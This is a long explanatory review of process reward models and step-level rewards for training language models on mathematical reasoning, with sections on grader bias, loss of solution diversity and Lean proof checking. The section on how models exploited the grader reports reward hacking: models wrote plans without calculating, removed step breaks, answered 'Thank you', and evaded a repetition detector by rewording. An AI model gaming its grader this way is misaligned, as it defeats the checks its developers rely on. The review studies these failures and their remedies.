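The method also needs a baseline. For the right-answer reward, Cheng and colleagues use RLOO, which compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this baseline as very close to GRPO's group average. The process rewards have a separate baseline, also taken from the other solutions, and its exact form turned out to matter.

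The team trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. Each model was trained with right-answer rewards only, with step scores only, and with step scores on all problems plus right-answer rewards on a tenth of them. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Right answers | Step scores | Step scores + right answers for 10% of problems |
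|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Models rewarded with step scores alone did about as well as models rewarded for right answers alone, and models rewarded with a mixture of the two did best. With step scores, the models also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems, though that figure doesn't include the human work that went into PRM800K.

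The most striking result, 53.3%, depends on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The mixture scored 82.5% there and each of the other two rewards scored 60%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture's average lead over rewarding right answers was only 0.6 percentage points. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence because the lead was spread over four of the five benchmarks.

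Adding the scores in the usual way failed quickly. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed after about 25 updates, and by update 80 the model's average was around 30%, well below where it started. This happened even when a tenth of the problems had rewards for right answers.

### How the models exploited the grader

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking. Which one appeared depended on how they calculated the reward.

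When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the model learned to write plans without solving the problems. The process reward model gave high scores to introductory steps that announced an approach, and lower scores to calculations, which can be wrong. One problem asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use, ending with an instruction to add the results, but never calculated anything. A grader that checks only validity is unlikely to penalize this, since a sensible plan contains no false statement.

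The model learned to put its whole solution into one step when the researchers used a different baseline, subtracting the average step reward of the other solutions from every step. Of two solutions with the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more. The PRM recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. In the paper's example, a long solution about the median of an isosceles triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32 gives √545 instead of 30. The solution is a single block of text, so the PRM could only score it as a whole. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length instead of the number of steps.

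The last kind appeared even with the minimum. After about 270 updates on step scores alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening remark gets the same score whether or not a solution follows. Every run that used only PRM scores eventually showed reward hacking. The accuracies in the table come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't include the later decline.

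Rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this throughout the main experiments. The PRM could still overrate "Thank you", but a policy that wrote it would lose the reward on the problems with known answers. The remedy therefore requires answers that a program can check, but only for a small share of the problems.

These failures suggest that changing how step scores are combined mostly changes which shortcut increases the reward. Summing the scores favours solutions with more steps, while taking the minimum favours solutions with fewer, because the minimum can only stay the same or fall as steps are added.

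The answer check had a weakness too. In another run, the team doubled the weight of the process rewards, and the model began to produce very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The program rewarded them as correct, and training collapsed four updates after they first appeared, at update 365. The researchers then withheld rewards from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the detector missed.

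### Rewarding progress under another model

If a model pads its solutions because every acceptable step is rewarded, an obvious remedy is to reward only steps that improve the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues therefore reward progress, which they define as the change a step makes in a separate prover model's chance of finishing the solution correctly.

Adding up progress scores as the reward would teach the policy little new. The scores sum to the final result minus the earlier chance of success, so on average the update reinforces the same steps as a reward for correct answers would, but with less random variation.

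To give the policy new information, the algorithm can add each step's own progress to that step's advantage, without adding the progress of later steps. If the prover is the policy itself, this changes nothing on average, because outcome rewards averaged over enough solutions already estimate a step's progress under the policy. A different prover can reveal differences between steps that don't show up in the policy's own results. Suppose a strong policy succeeds 90% of the time after either a neat step or a clumsy one, because it can recover from clumsy steps. A weaker prover might succeed 50% of the time after the neat step and 20% after the clumsy one. Setlur and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that a weak prover can substantially improve a stronger policy.

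They trained a PRM to predict progress under such provers, so that they didn't need new rollouts for every step. Search with this PRM was more than 8% more accurate than search with ORMs, and between 1.5 and 5 times as compute-efficient. They also report that progress rewards improved exploration in reinforcement learning. But this PRM is still a learned grader, and if it wrongly predicts a small gain for a filler step, the policy can collect that gain every time it writes the step.

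A more recent method uses a similar idea outside mathematics. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) trains agents that collect facts to answer a user's question, and it calculates:

total advantage of a step = outcome advantage + Ω × change in estimated value

The outcome advantage comes from GRPO and is the same for every step in an attempt, while the second term varies by step. The weight Ω sets how much the step scores count. This method applies the idea of rewarding change, but it doesn't test Setlur and colleagues' results on mathematical problems.

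### Updating the grader during training

A PRM learns from solutions written before the policy's training begins. As the policy changes, it writes text unlike anything in the PRM's training data, such as a solution that consists of "Happy Birthday". *DeepSeekMath* therefore retrained the reward model on the policy's newest solutions, mixed with 10% of older data. It reports a significant improvement over two rounds of this, mostly in the first round.

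PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues presented in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), updates the grader throughout training and needs no step labels. It gets its step rewards from an "implicit" PRM, a language model trained only on whether whole solutions are right or wrong. The reward compares the probability that this model gives to a step with the probability under an unchanged reference model:

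reward of a step = β × log(probability under the grader / probability under the reference model)

With β at 1 and natural logarithms, a step earns about +0.69 if the grader assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does, and about −0.69 if the grader assigns it half. The step rewards add up to the value that the same formula gives for the whole solution. Training can therefore adjust the total to match the outcome, and the formula divides that total among the steps.

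The advantage over a PRM like the one in *Stop Summation* is that new labels cost almost nothing. If the policy starts writing "Thank you", the answer check will mark those solutions wrong and the grader can learn from them straight away, whereas new human labels would take much longer. But the labels still record only whether the final answer is right, so false steps that keep leading to right answers go uncorrected.

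Cheng and colleagues note that methods of this kind still rely heavily on rewards for right answers. In their comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9% on the five benchmarks. Their own models, trained from the same base model, averaged 48.3% when rewarded only for right answers and 49.3% when rewarded only with step scores. The PRIME model came from a different project with its own training setup, so differences this small don't show which method is better.

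Developers can also score steps without a specially trained PRM. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) uses a large reasoning model as the judge. It attributes the declining interest in process rewards to inaccurate PRMs, reward hacking and the strength of outcome-based methods. A capable judge may be less likely to give filler high scores, though it costs more to run.

### Using the grader only to find the first mistake

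Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, object to using step scores as rewards at all, since it is hard to say what a score of 0.7 should mean. Finding the first wrong step has a clearer right answer, and benchmarks such as ProcessBench already test it. In their method, VPPO, a program checks the final answer, and the PRM only has to find the first mistake in solutions known to be wrong. Before subtracting a baseline, each token gets:

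- 1 if the solution is correct
- α if the solution is wrong and the token comes before the first mistake
- 0 if the solution is wrong and the token comes at or after the first mistake

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5 and steps of equal length, the correct solution in the earlier pair averages 1 and the wrong one 0.375, so the baseline is about 0.69. The correct solution's tokens get an advantage of +0.31, and those in the mistaken step get −0.69. The three sound steps before the mistake would get −0.19, but for more capable models the method raises negative values in the sound part to zero, so the policy learns to avoid the mistake but not the steps that led up to it.

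This also lets the policy learn from groups in which every solution is wrong. The researchers prove that, for a simplified tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, rather than exponentially, as it does with outcome rewards.

Wrong solutions often contain useful steps. Of 3,000 wrong solutions from training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and on average the mistake came about a third of the way through. On eight of 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American high-school competition, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of one of those attempts. However, the model got 32 further tries from each failed attempt, or up to 1,024 per problem, so the extra tries alone may explain some of the eight successes.

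Liu and colleagues report that VPPO did better than outcome rewards and earlier PRM-based methods on several mathematics benchmarks. It leaves less room for reward hacking because longer solutions get no extra reward and a wrong answer always gets less than a right one. But a solution that reaches the right answer through nonsensical steps still gets the full reward on every token, so the method cannot directly reduce trace error.

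### Do step rewards make reasoning more legible and safer?

Lightman and colleagues expect process supervision to produce reasoning that people can follow, because it encourages models to use steps humans have endorsed. They also consider outcome supervision harder to scrutinise. They argue that, in the worst case, a model rewarded for outcomes could learn to exploit the reward and become misaligned.

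Their own experiments couldn't test this, because they used the PRM only to select solutions. When other researchers trained models on step scores, the solutions often became harder to read. One model padded its solutions with emojis and another removed its paragraph breaks, because doing so increased the reward. The models learned to write what the PRM scored highly, and its scores only imperfectly matched human judgment. The same studies show that better-designed rewards can prevent the most obvious failures. However, both Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues measured success by final answers, so their results don't show whether the improved rewards also made the reasoning sounder or easier to read.

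The safety argument is harder to apply to the private reasoning of current models. As of September 2026, OpenAI, where Lightman and colleagues did their work, keeps automated graders from seeing a model's private reasoning during reinforcement learning. Researchers have found that training pressure on private reasoning can make it less informative about what the model is doing.

This is compatible with grading the steps of the presented solution. That solution is meant to convince a reader, so it is reasonable to reward a model for making every line correct and easy to check. Private reasoning is useful to a developer as evidence of how the model arrived at its answer, and sound-looking reasoning becomes weaker evidence if a grader rewards the model for producing it.

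Training can change a model's private reasoning even when graders never see it. Under GRPO, a reward based only on the answer applies to every token the model wrote, so it also makes the private reasoning more or less probable. Rewarding the model for presenting a clear solution might also affect how it reasons in private, since the same network writes both.

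## Does penalising unfamiliar but valid steps discourage novel solutions?

A policy trained on step scores learns to avoid the steps its grader rejects, including valid ones. If the grader's mistakes fell evenly on all valid steps, they would mostly make training slower. The worry is that they fall more often on unusual steps, so that the policy gradually drops methods that work but look strange. The argument has three premises:

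- Graders reject unfamiliar valid steps more often than familiar ones.
- Training acts on these rejections, so the policy uses unfamiliar methods less.
- Some of the lost methods would have been useful, for example on problems where the usual method fails.

The labelling rules are one reason a grader could come to reject a valid but unusual step. The labellers for PRM800K had to fail steps that were unreasonable or hard to check, and an unusual step is more likely to seem so. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to limit this kind of bias. Any grader that compares each step with a reference solution has the bias built in, including the one used by Palandye and colleagues.

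Rollout labels can penalise a new method, because the model that continues from a step is less likely to reach the correct answer by a route it has rarely seen. Even if all the labels are right, a learned grader can misjudge steps unlike those in its training data.

### An example with two routes

Suppose a policy can solve a type of problem by a familiar route, which gives the right answer 60% of the time, or by a novel route, which does so 70% of the time. The novel route has three steps. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and the grader accepts every step, and 0 otherwise. The grader never rejects a valid step on the familiar route, but it falsely rejects each step of the novel one 20% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the novel route's expected reward is:

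0.7 × 0.8³ = 0.36

Training therefore favours the familiar route, although it is the worse one. The preference flips when the false-rejection rate is about 5%:

| False rejections per novel step | Expected reward, novel route | Expected reward, familiar route |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The harm comes from falsely rejecting novel steps more often than familiar ones, not from strictness itself. If the familiar route also had three steps and the grader falsely rejected 20% of those too, the expected reward would be 0.36 for the novel route and 0.31 for the familiar one, and training would again favour the better route. But if the novel route had six steps, its expected reward would be only 0.18 at the same 20% rate, so a grader with no bias against novelty can still discourage a new method that needs more steps.

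The policy also has to sample a route before any reward can reinforce it. If it samples the novel route once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 32 solutions will contain that route only about 3% of the time. In the other 97% of groups, GRPO cannot reinforce the route, however good the grader is.

### Do graders reject unfamiliar steps more often?

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the idea that PRMs prefer familiar reasoning. It reports that PRMs tend to select responses with "similar underlying patterns". The researchers had a language model answer mathematics and programming problems, then used one PRM to select among the mathematics answers and another to select among the programming answers. They measured how strongly each answer engaged each of a model's parameters, and compared these measurements between the mathematics and programming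 answers. The similarity score was 26.75 without any selection and 30.95 when PRMs had selected both sets of answers.

This comparison is weak evidence that PRMs are biased against novelty. A good PRM selects more correct answers, and correct answers may resemble each other more than wrong ones do, whatever method produced them. The comparison also doesn't include any valid but unusual step that a PRM rejected.

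Other results in the same study suggest the opposite. A PRM trained on mathematics was about as good at choosing programs as a PRM trained on programming. For example, when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to the programming problems in HumanEval+, the mathematics PRM's choices were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the programming PRM and 81.5% for majority voting. The mathematics PRM could evidently judge material unlike the labelled steps it was trained on, though its base model had probably seen plenty of code. Choosing among solutions is also a lenient test, because a PRM that marked down every line of code by the same amount would still rank the programs correctly. If its scores were used in training with a fixed pass mark, the same PRM could fail many valid lines.

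Pandit and colleagues' tests of AI graders give a better hint of familiarity bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 7% of its own correct steps but 15% of GPT-5's. If a grader rejected familiar and novel steps at those rates in the two-route example, and both routes had three steps, training would favour the worse route, which would score 0.48 against 0.43 for the better one. But GPT-5's steps did not necessarily come from a different method, and its correct steps may also have been harder to follow.

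Lightman and colleagues give an example in which a PRM ranked a rare correct solution first. The problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. Their solution-writing model got it right in only 0.1% of attempts, or about two of the 1,860 solutions, because it is hard to see which identities will help. The top-ranked solution rewrites 200° as 180° + 20°, then 100° as 90° + 10°, and finally 20° as 30° − 10°, after which most of the terms cancel and leave −√3.

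The example shows that a PRM can accept a rare sequence of steps, but every step in it uses a standard identity from school trigonometry. It doesn't show how the PRM would treat a kind of step it had never seen. The researchers also chose the example because it was impressive, so we can't infer from it how often the PRM overlooked other rare solutions. And the PRM had been trained on solutions by the same model to the same kind of problem, so the step-by-step style was very familiar.

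PRMs also tend to be lenient, which limits how many valid steps they reject. Lightman and colleagues' large PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller graders, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. In one of their examples, the PRM accepts a strangely justified step, then flags the real mistake on the next line. One PRM that Agrawal and colleagues tested rejected only 4.3% of valid steps.

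However, a grader with a low average false-rejection rate can still be strongly biased against unusual steps. Suppose one valid step in ten is unusual, and a grader rejects 25% of the unusual steps and 2% of the others. Its overall false-rejection rate is 4.3%, the same as for the PRM that Agrawal and colleagues tested. Yet in the two-route example, the novel route would earn 0.30 and the familiar route 0.56. To find out whether graders have this bias, researchers would need to report false rejections separately for common and uncommon methods, which the main benchmarks of step graders don't do.

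False rejection also affects programs that check only the answer. A program that compares text may fail a model for answering 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Yang and colleagues mention two small models, xVerify and TinyV, that recognise equivalent answers or catch right answers that rule-based matching has rejected. These mistakes mostly concern how a model writes its answer. The model can learn the expected format without giving up its method, so they threaten novelty less than a grader that fails the method itself.

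### How training could enlarge a small bias

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model how training changes the probabilities of different solutions. If a and b are two solutions, and z is the logarithm of a's probability divided by b's, then in their simplified model:

rate of change of z = (score of a − score of b) − ε × z

The number ε is the weight of an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many solutions. Without the bonus, even a small, constant difference in score steadily shifts probability to the higher-scoring solution until the other has almost none.

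We can apply this to the two-route example by treating each route as a single solution and its expected reward as its score. With a 20% false-rejection rate, the familiar route scores 0.24 more than the novel one. Without an entropy bonus (ε = 0), the familiar route's advantage grows exponentially until the novel route almost disappears. If ε is 0.1, z settles at 0.24 / 0.1 = 2.4, and the policy takes the familiar route about 11 times as often as the novel one. With the same ε and a grader that made no mistakes, it would take the novel route about 2.7 times as often as the familiar one. The entropy bonus keeps either route from disappearing completely, but it doesn't correct the grader's bias against the novel one.

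The effect of a false rejection on training depends on the reward design. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* describes a method in which a large reasoning model judges each thought in a policy's reasoning. In a correct solution, each accepted thought earns a bonus and each rejected one gets a penalty of the same size. That size increases with the policy's success rate on the problem, from zero when every attempt fails to a maximum when every attempt succeeds. The aim is to refine reasoning that already works. But if the judge rejects thoughts because the method is unusual, the penalty is largest on easy problems, where the right answers are the best evidence that the method is sound.

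These calculations show what could happen, but apparently no published experiment has varied only how often a grader falsely rejects novel steps and measured which methods the policy then stops using. The claim that false rejections drive out novel methods therefore rests on theory and indirect evidence. Researchers could test it on problems with two known methods. They could start with a reliable checker, make it reject 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the valid steps from the less common method, and train a copy of the same model at each rate.

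### Do outcome rewards keep more methods alive?

A program that checks only the final answer cannot reject a step for being unfamiliar. In the two-route example, it would give the novel route its full 0.70. Yet models trained on outcome rewards also appear to lose variety, so these rewards may not protect unusual methods.

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%. But with 512 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would still solve only A. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

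In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on checkable answers did better than their base models with few attempts but worse with many. This held for several families of models and several training algorithms. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning paths. They conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely and doesn't add new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could add new reasoning patterns.

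Later work disputes how general this is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of outcome-based reinforcement learning and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in three sets of competition problems. They report that every method substantially improved on the base model, even at 1,024 attempts.

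Neither result settles whether training removes valid methods, because both depend largely on final answers. Two of the three sets that Hu and colleagues used come from AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that gets 1,024 attempts may reach some right answers by luck or through faulty reasoning. That could make the range of either a base model or a trained model look wider than it is.

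### Narrowing with an exact checker

Formal proofs avoid this problem, because a lucky guess doesn't pass as a proof. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used Lean, a proof assistant that accepts valid proofs however unusual they are, to study the loss of variety. They trained a theorem-proving model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempted proofs per theorem. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. They cut proofs off at 512 tokens, but more than 99.5% fitted within the limit, so valid proofs were almost never rejected.

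The model still became narrower. On 200 theorems it hadn't trained on, GRPO clearly improved its success with 1 to 16 attempts. The improvement shrank as the number of attempts grew, and with the largest numbers, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original.

He and colleagues explain the result with a short calculation. If a model proves a theorem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

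1 − (1 − p)^N

In this case, GRPO lets one update raise the probability of a good solution to at most about 1.2 times its old value. For a theorem that the model proves half the time, that increase raises single-attempt success from 50% to 60%, but success in 512 attempts was already practically certain. For a theorem it proves once in 512 attempts, single-attempt success hardly changes, but success in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. To improve results over many attempts, training therefore has to make rare proofs more likely.

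GRPO did this badly. The researchers ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by how probable they were before training, then checked which had become more probable afterwards. The most common proofs were the most likely to gain probability, and the rarest almost never did. The researchers call this "rank bias". Nothing in GRPO's formula favours common solutions, so they suspect the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns the formula into changes in the network's parameters.

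Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reach a related conclusion about GRPO from theory. In their model, GRPO gives all correct solutions the same score, so on average their proportions stay the same. But nothing restores those proportions after a random change, so the share of a solution that happens to be missing from a few batches can drift towards zero. They predict that variety disappears faster with STaR, which repeatedly trains a model on its own correct solutions. A correct solution that starts out slightly more common appears more often in the training data, which makes it more common still, until it takes over. But He and colleagues found an active bias in GRPO where the theory predicts only random drift, so real training may lose variety faster than the theory suggests.

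The team tried two remedies. The "unlikeliness reward" gives rarer correct proofs slightly more than common ones:

reward = (1 if the proof is valid, otherwise 0) × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G)

G is the number of proofs in the group, and the rank runs from the most to the least probable. In a group of 32, the most probable proof receives a reward of about 0.75 if it is valid, and the least probable about 1. An invalid proof receives no reward, however unusual it is. The other remedy was to make several updates on each batch of proofs instead of one. Once the common proofs reach the limit on how far their probability can rise, later updates act on the rare ones.

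The researchers compared the versions by how many training theorems each solved in its 32 attempts during a single pass through the data. This is a reasonable test because the model hadn't trained on a theorem before attempting it.

| Training | Updates per batch | Theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO with a larger drift penalty | 2 | 8,008 |
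| GRPO with a larger drift penalty | 3 | 8,006 |
| The same penalty + unlikeliness reward | 1 | 8,023 |
| The same penalty + unlikeliness reward | 2 | 8,065 |

The best version solved 205 more theorems than standard GRPO, but it combined the unlikeliness reward with two other changes, a larger penalty for drifting from the original model and two updates per batch. The fairest test of the reward compares the two versions that both had those other changes. The reward added 57 theorems, or 0.6% of the total. The benefit was larger when the team gave the models many attempts at the 200 held-out theorems, but success with one or two attempts fell slightly.

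Standard GRPO doesn't always lower a model's success rate over many attempts. DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version of the same prover solved 87.5% of the held-out theorems in 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the original model. He and colleagues reached 88.8% after training on a larger set of theorems with all their changes. They caution that models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

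*Rewarding the Unlikely* shows that a policy can lose variety even when it is trained with a checker that rejects no unusual steps. A loss of variety in a policy trained with a PRM therefore doesn't show that the PRM rejected such steps. Any valid steps the PRM did reject would add to the narrowing that the algorithm causes by itself. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare a policy trained on a PRM's scores with one trained by the same algorithm and an exact checker.

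Whether an algorithm penalises wrong solutions or rewards right ones may also affect diversity. *CoRPO* (2025) summarises a finding by other researchers that only penalising wrong solutions improved success at every number of attempts, while only rewarding right ones reduced diversity. If this holds generally, penalties are a good way to preserve the variety of a policy's solutions, but only if the grader doesn't mistake valid new methods for errors. Otherwise, the penalties would reduce that variety.

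### Different wording and different methods

To test whether the lost solutions would have been useful, Hu and colleagues sorted the solutions that a policy wrote during training into a more diverse and a less diverse set, then trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the more diverse set scored 1.8 percentage points higher on mathematics benchmarks and 2.6 points higher on tests in other subjects. During training, the share of problems on which its every attempt failed was also 3.1 points lower. These results suggest that variety helps, but that conclusion depends on what the team counted as diverse.

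They used two measures. The textual measure is based on how few word sequences a solution shares with the other solutions in its group. The equational measure is the share of a solution's formulas that appear in none of the others:

equational diversity = formulas found only in this solution / all formulas in this solution

Neither identifies the mathematical method itself. Suppose three solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 all factor it as (x − 2)(x − 3), and one of them calls the unknown n instead of x. Every formula containing n counts as new under this definition, although the method is the same. A fourth solution that completes the square uses a different method, but if it copies the problem and states the roots in the same way as the others, some of its formulas count as shared. It could then be rated less diverse than the solution that only changed a letter.

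Measures based on embeddings have a similar weakness. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, and similar texts tend to get similar numbers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, use embeddings to argue that ordinary rewards ignore diverse reasoning. In their main example, two correct solutions to the same sequence problem earned nearly equal rewards of 2.78 and 2.86. One solution thinks aloud and corrects itself with phrases such as "Wait, actually", and the other sets out its notation and checks the result at the end. The researchers describe these as distinct algorithmic approaches, but most of the differences they point to are in style, and a policy could satisfy an embedding-based measure by changing its tone.

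Hu and colleagues checked whether their method improved more than the wording by having a language model rank solutions from different training methods. It ranked theirs first in 76.4% of cases, but it judged completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, not novelty. The result is evidence that their model wrote better solutions, but it provides little evidence of whether the model used more solution methods.

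The count of distinct proofs in *Rewarding the Unlikely* has the same limit, since two proofs with different text can use the same idea. A better measure would compare the facts that solutions rely on and how they combine them. It would treat factoring and completing the square as different methods, but wouldn't distinguish solutions that differ only in their variable names. This would require a human expert or a capable AI judge, and the AI judge might also be less reliable on methods it hasn't seen.

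### Paying for variety among correct solutions

If training neglects rare solutions, an obvious remedy is to reward them more. Hu and colleagues' method, DIVER, adds a diversity bonus to the usual reward for a correct solution. They cap the bonus and reduce its weight as training continues. When they gave the bonus to all solutions, or only to wrong ones, accuracy fell sharply. The solutions also became extremely long, because rambling is an easy way to differ from the rest of a group. A length penalty stopped the rambling but didn't restore the accuracy.

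With the bonus restricted to correct solutions, DIVER did better than its closest competitors. These are average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three benchmarks in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 27.3 |
| GRPO with a looser limit on probability increases | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| Entropy-based exploration | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| DIVER, textual measure | 42.3 | 58.4 |
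| DIVER, equational measure | 43.0 | 56.5 |
| DIVER, both measures | 43.1 | 58.8 |

The gain over GRPO is 2.4 points in mathematics and 3.6 points in the other subjects. One of the largest gains the researchers highlight, 6.7 points on AIME 2025 with 32 attempts per problem, amounts to solving two more of the 30 problems. But the method also beat GRPO by 1.5 to 1.7 points in mathematics on three other models, which makes the overall improvement more credible.

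The team also offers a proof that the bonus never changes which policy is best. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which makes a solution's total bonus proportional to its diversity. Two correct solutions that used to earn the same reward then earn different ones, so a policy that was among the best may no longer be. The bonus is useful because it changes the policy's incentives. The experiments are better evidence for it than the proof.

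*DRA-GRPO* reduces the rewards of solutions that resemble others in their group:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + sum of similarities to the other solutions)

Suppose four solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1 each. Three have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.3 to the fourth. After the adjustment, each of the three gets 1 / (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3), or 0.32, and the fourth gets 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 0.53. GRPO would otherwise treat the four alike, but with these rewards it raises the probability of the unusual solution and lowers that of the other three.

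On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the adjustment raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.9 points with GRPO and by 2.2 points with a GRPO variant, reaching 58.2%. On a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the gain was only 0.8 points, from 73.3% to 74.1%. The researchers argue that the adjustment corrects for the policy's tendency to oversample common solutions, so that all good solutions count about equally. However, it can't encourage a method that the policy never generates, because it only adjusts rewards for solutions that appear in the group.

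Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, address this by having the model list up to five solution outlines, then select one and work it out. The model earns a diversity bonus if the outlines differ from one another, but only when its final answer is right. The weight of this bonus rises during training so that the model learns to solve problems before it varies its approach. DIVER uses the opposite schedule. On nine benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 61.0% with this method and 53.8% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.0% and 53.7%, respectively.

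These gains are much larger than those of DIVER or *DRA-GRPO*, but the diversity bonus may explain only part of them. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model to imitate a more advanced model's solutions, and Yue and colleagues found that this kind of training could add new reasoning patterns. The method also gives the model a higher reward for selecting the outline it wrote with the least uncertainty, which could work against novelty because models are usually more certain about familiar ideas. The outlines may therefore become more varied while the model continues to choose the most conventional one.

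### Limiting the harm from a grader's mistakes

Diversity bonuses encourage a policy to keep producing unusual solutions, but they don't make a grader less likely to reject a valid step. If training gives the bonus only when a PRM accepts the whole solution, a valid solution that the PRM wrongly rejects loses the bonus too. The studies above used answer checks or Lean to decide what was correct, so their results don't show how well such bonuses would work with a biased step grader.

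Another approach is to restrict when a grader's judgements affect training. VPPO uses a PRM only to find the first mistake in solutions with wrong answers, so it cannot penalise a novel route to the right answer. Posterior GRPO, which Yang and colleagues describe, trains models to write code and adds a reward for the quality of the reasoning only if the final program is correct. This prevents good-looking reasoning from making up for a program that fails. But a grader that scores familiar reasoning higher could still favour one correct program over another, a bias that VPPO rules out.

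A grader can also treat doubtful steps as neutral. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* takes a similar approach to wrong answers, penalising only the thoughts directly responsible for the error so that the policy isn't discouraged from ideas it tried but didn't fully explore. PRM800K has neutral labels too, and Lightman and colleagues found that counting neutral steps as good made little difference to which solutions their PRM selected. This suggests that developers can give ambiguous steps the benefit of the doubt without selecting worse solutions, but it doesn't show what would happen if a policy trained on such scores learned to write ambiguous steps.

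A grader could also abstain from judging steps it finds unfamiliar. In the two-route example, it would have to abstain on about three-quarters of the novel steps it now falsely rejects to lower the false rejection rate for novel steps from 20% to 5%. Abstaining on half of them would leave the novel route with an expected reward of 0.51, still below the familiar route's 0.60. The grader would therefore need to identify fairly accurately which steps it can't judge reliably. Those steps would also need a second check, or the policy could learn to write false steps that look unfamiliar. None of the studies discussed here tests an abstaining grader as a source of rewards.

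For some kinds of reasoning, developers can replace the learned grader with a program that checks logical consequences. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) does this for logic puzzles. The model writes each step both in ordinary language and in a formal notation that a solver can read. The process reward gives a weight of 0.40 to novel deductions and 0.30 to consistency with the final solution, and it subtracts up to 0.15 for contradictions. A separate reward component gives the right answer a weight of 0.60. The solver applies fixed rules, so a valid deduction doesn't have to resemble anything in a training set to earn credit. But a novel deduction can still be part of a familiar method, and the model earns this credit only for ideas it can express in the solver's notation.

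## How does a proof assistant check a step, and how are models trained with one?

A proof assistant can check deductions across much of mathematics, whereas a puzzle solver can check them only in the notation of its puzzles. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, much as a programmer writes code, and the software checks by fixed rules whether every inference follows. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Lean is the most widely adopted proof assistant. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, and its users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs can build on.

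### A proof in Lean, goal by goal

In 2022, OpenAI presented a model that wrote Lean proofs. One short example was to prove that x − p = 2 − 2p, given that x is less than 2 and |x − 2| = p. On paper, one would reason that x − 2 is negative, so its absolute value is 2 − x. That makes p equal to 2 − x, so x is 2 − p, and subtracting p from both sides gives x − p = 2 − 2p.

The Lean version begins with the statement, which declares that x and p are real numbers, names the two assumptions h₀ and h₁, and ends with the equation to prove. This equation is the first goal. The proof is a series of tactics, which are commands that finish a goal or replace it with others that should be easier. After each tactic, Lean displays the remaining goals, and the proof is complete when there are none.

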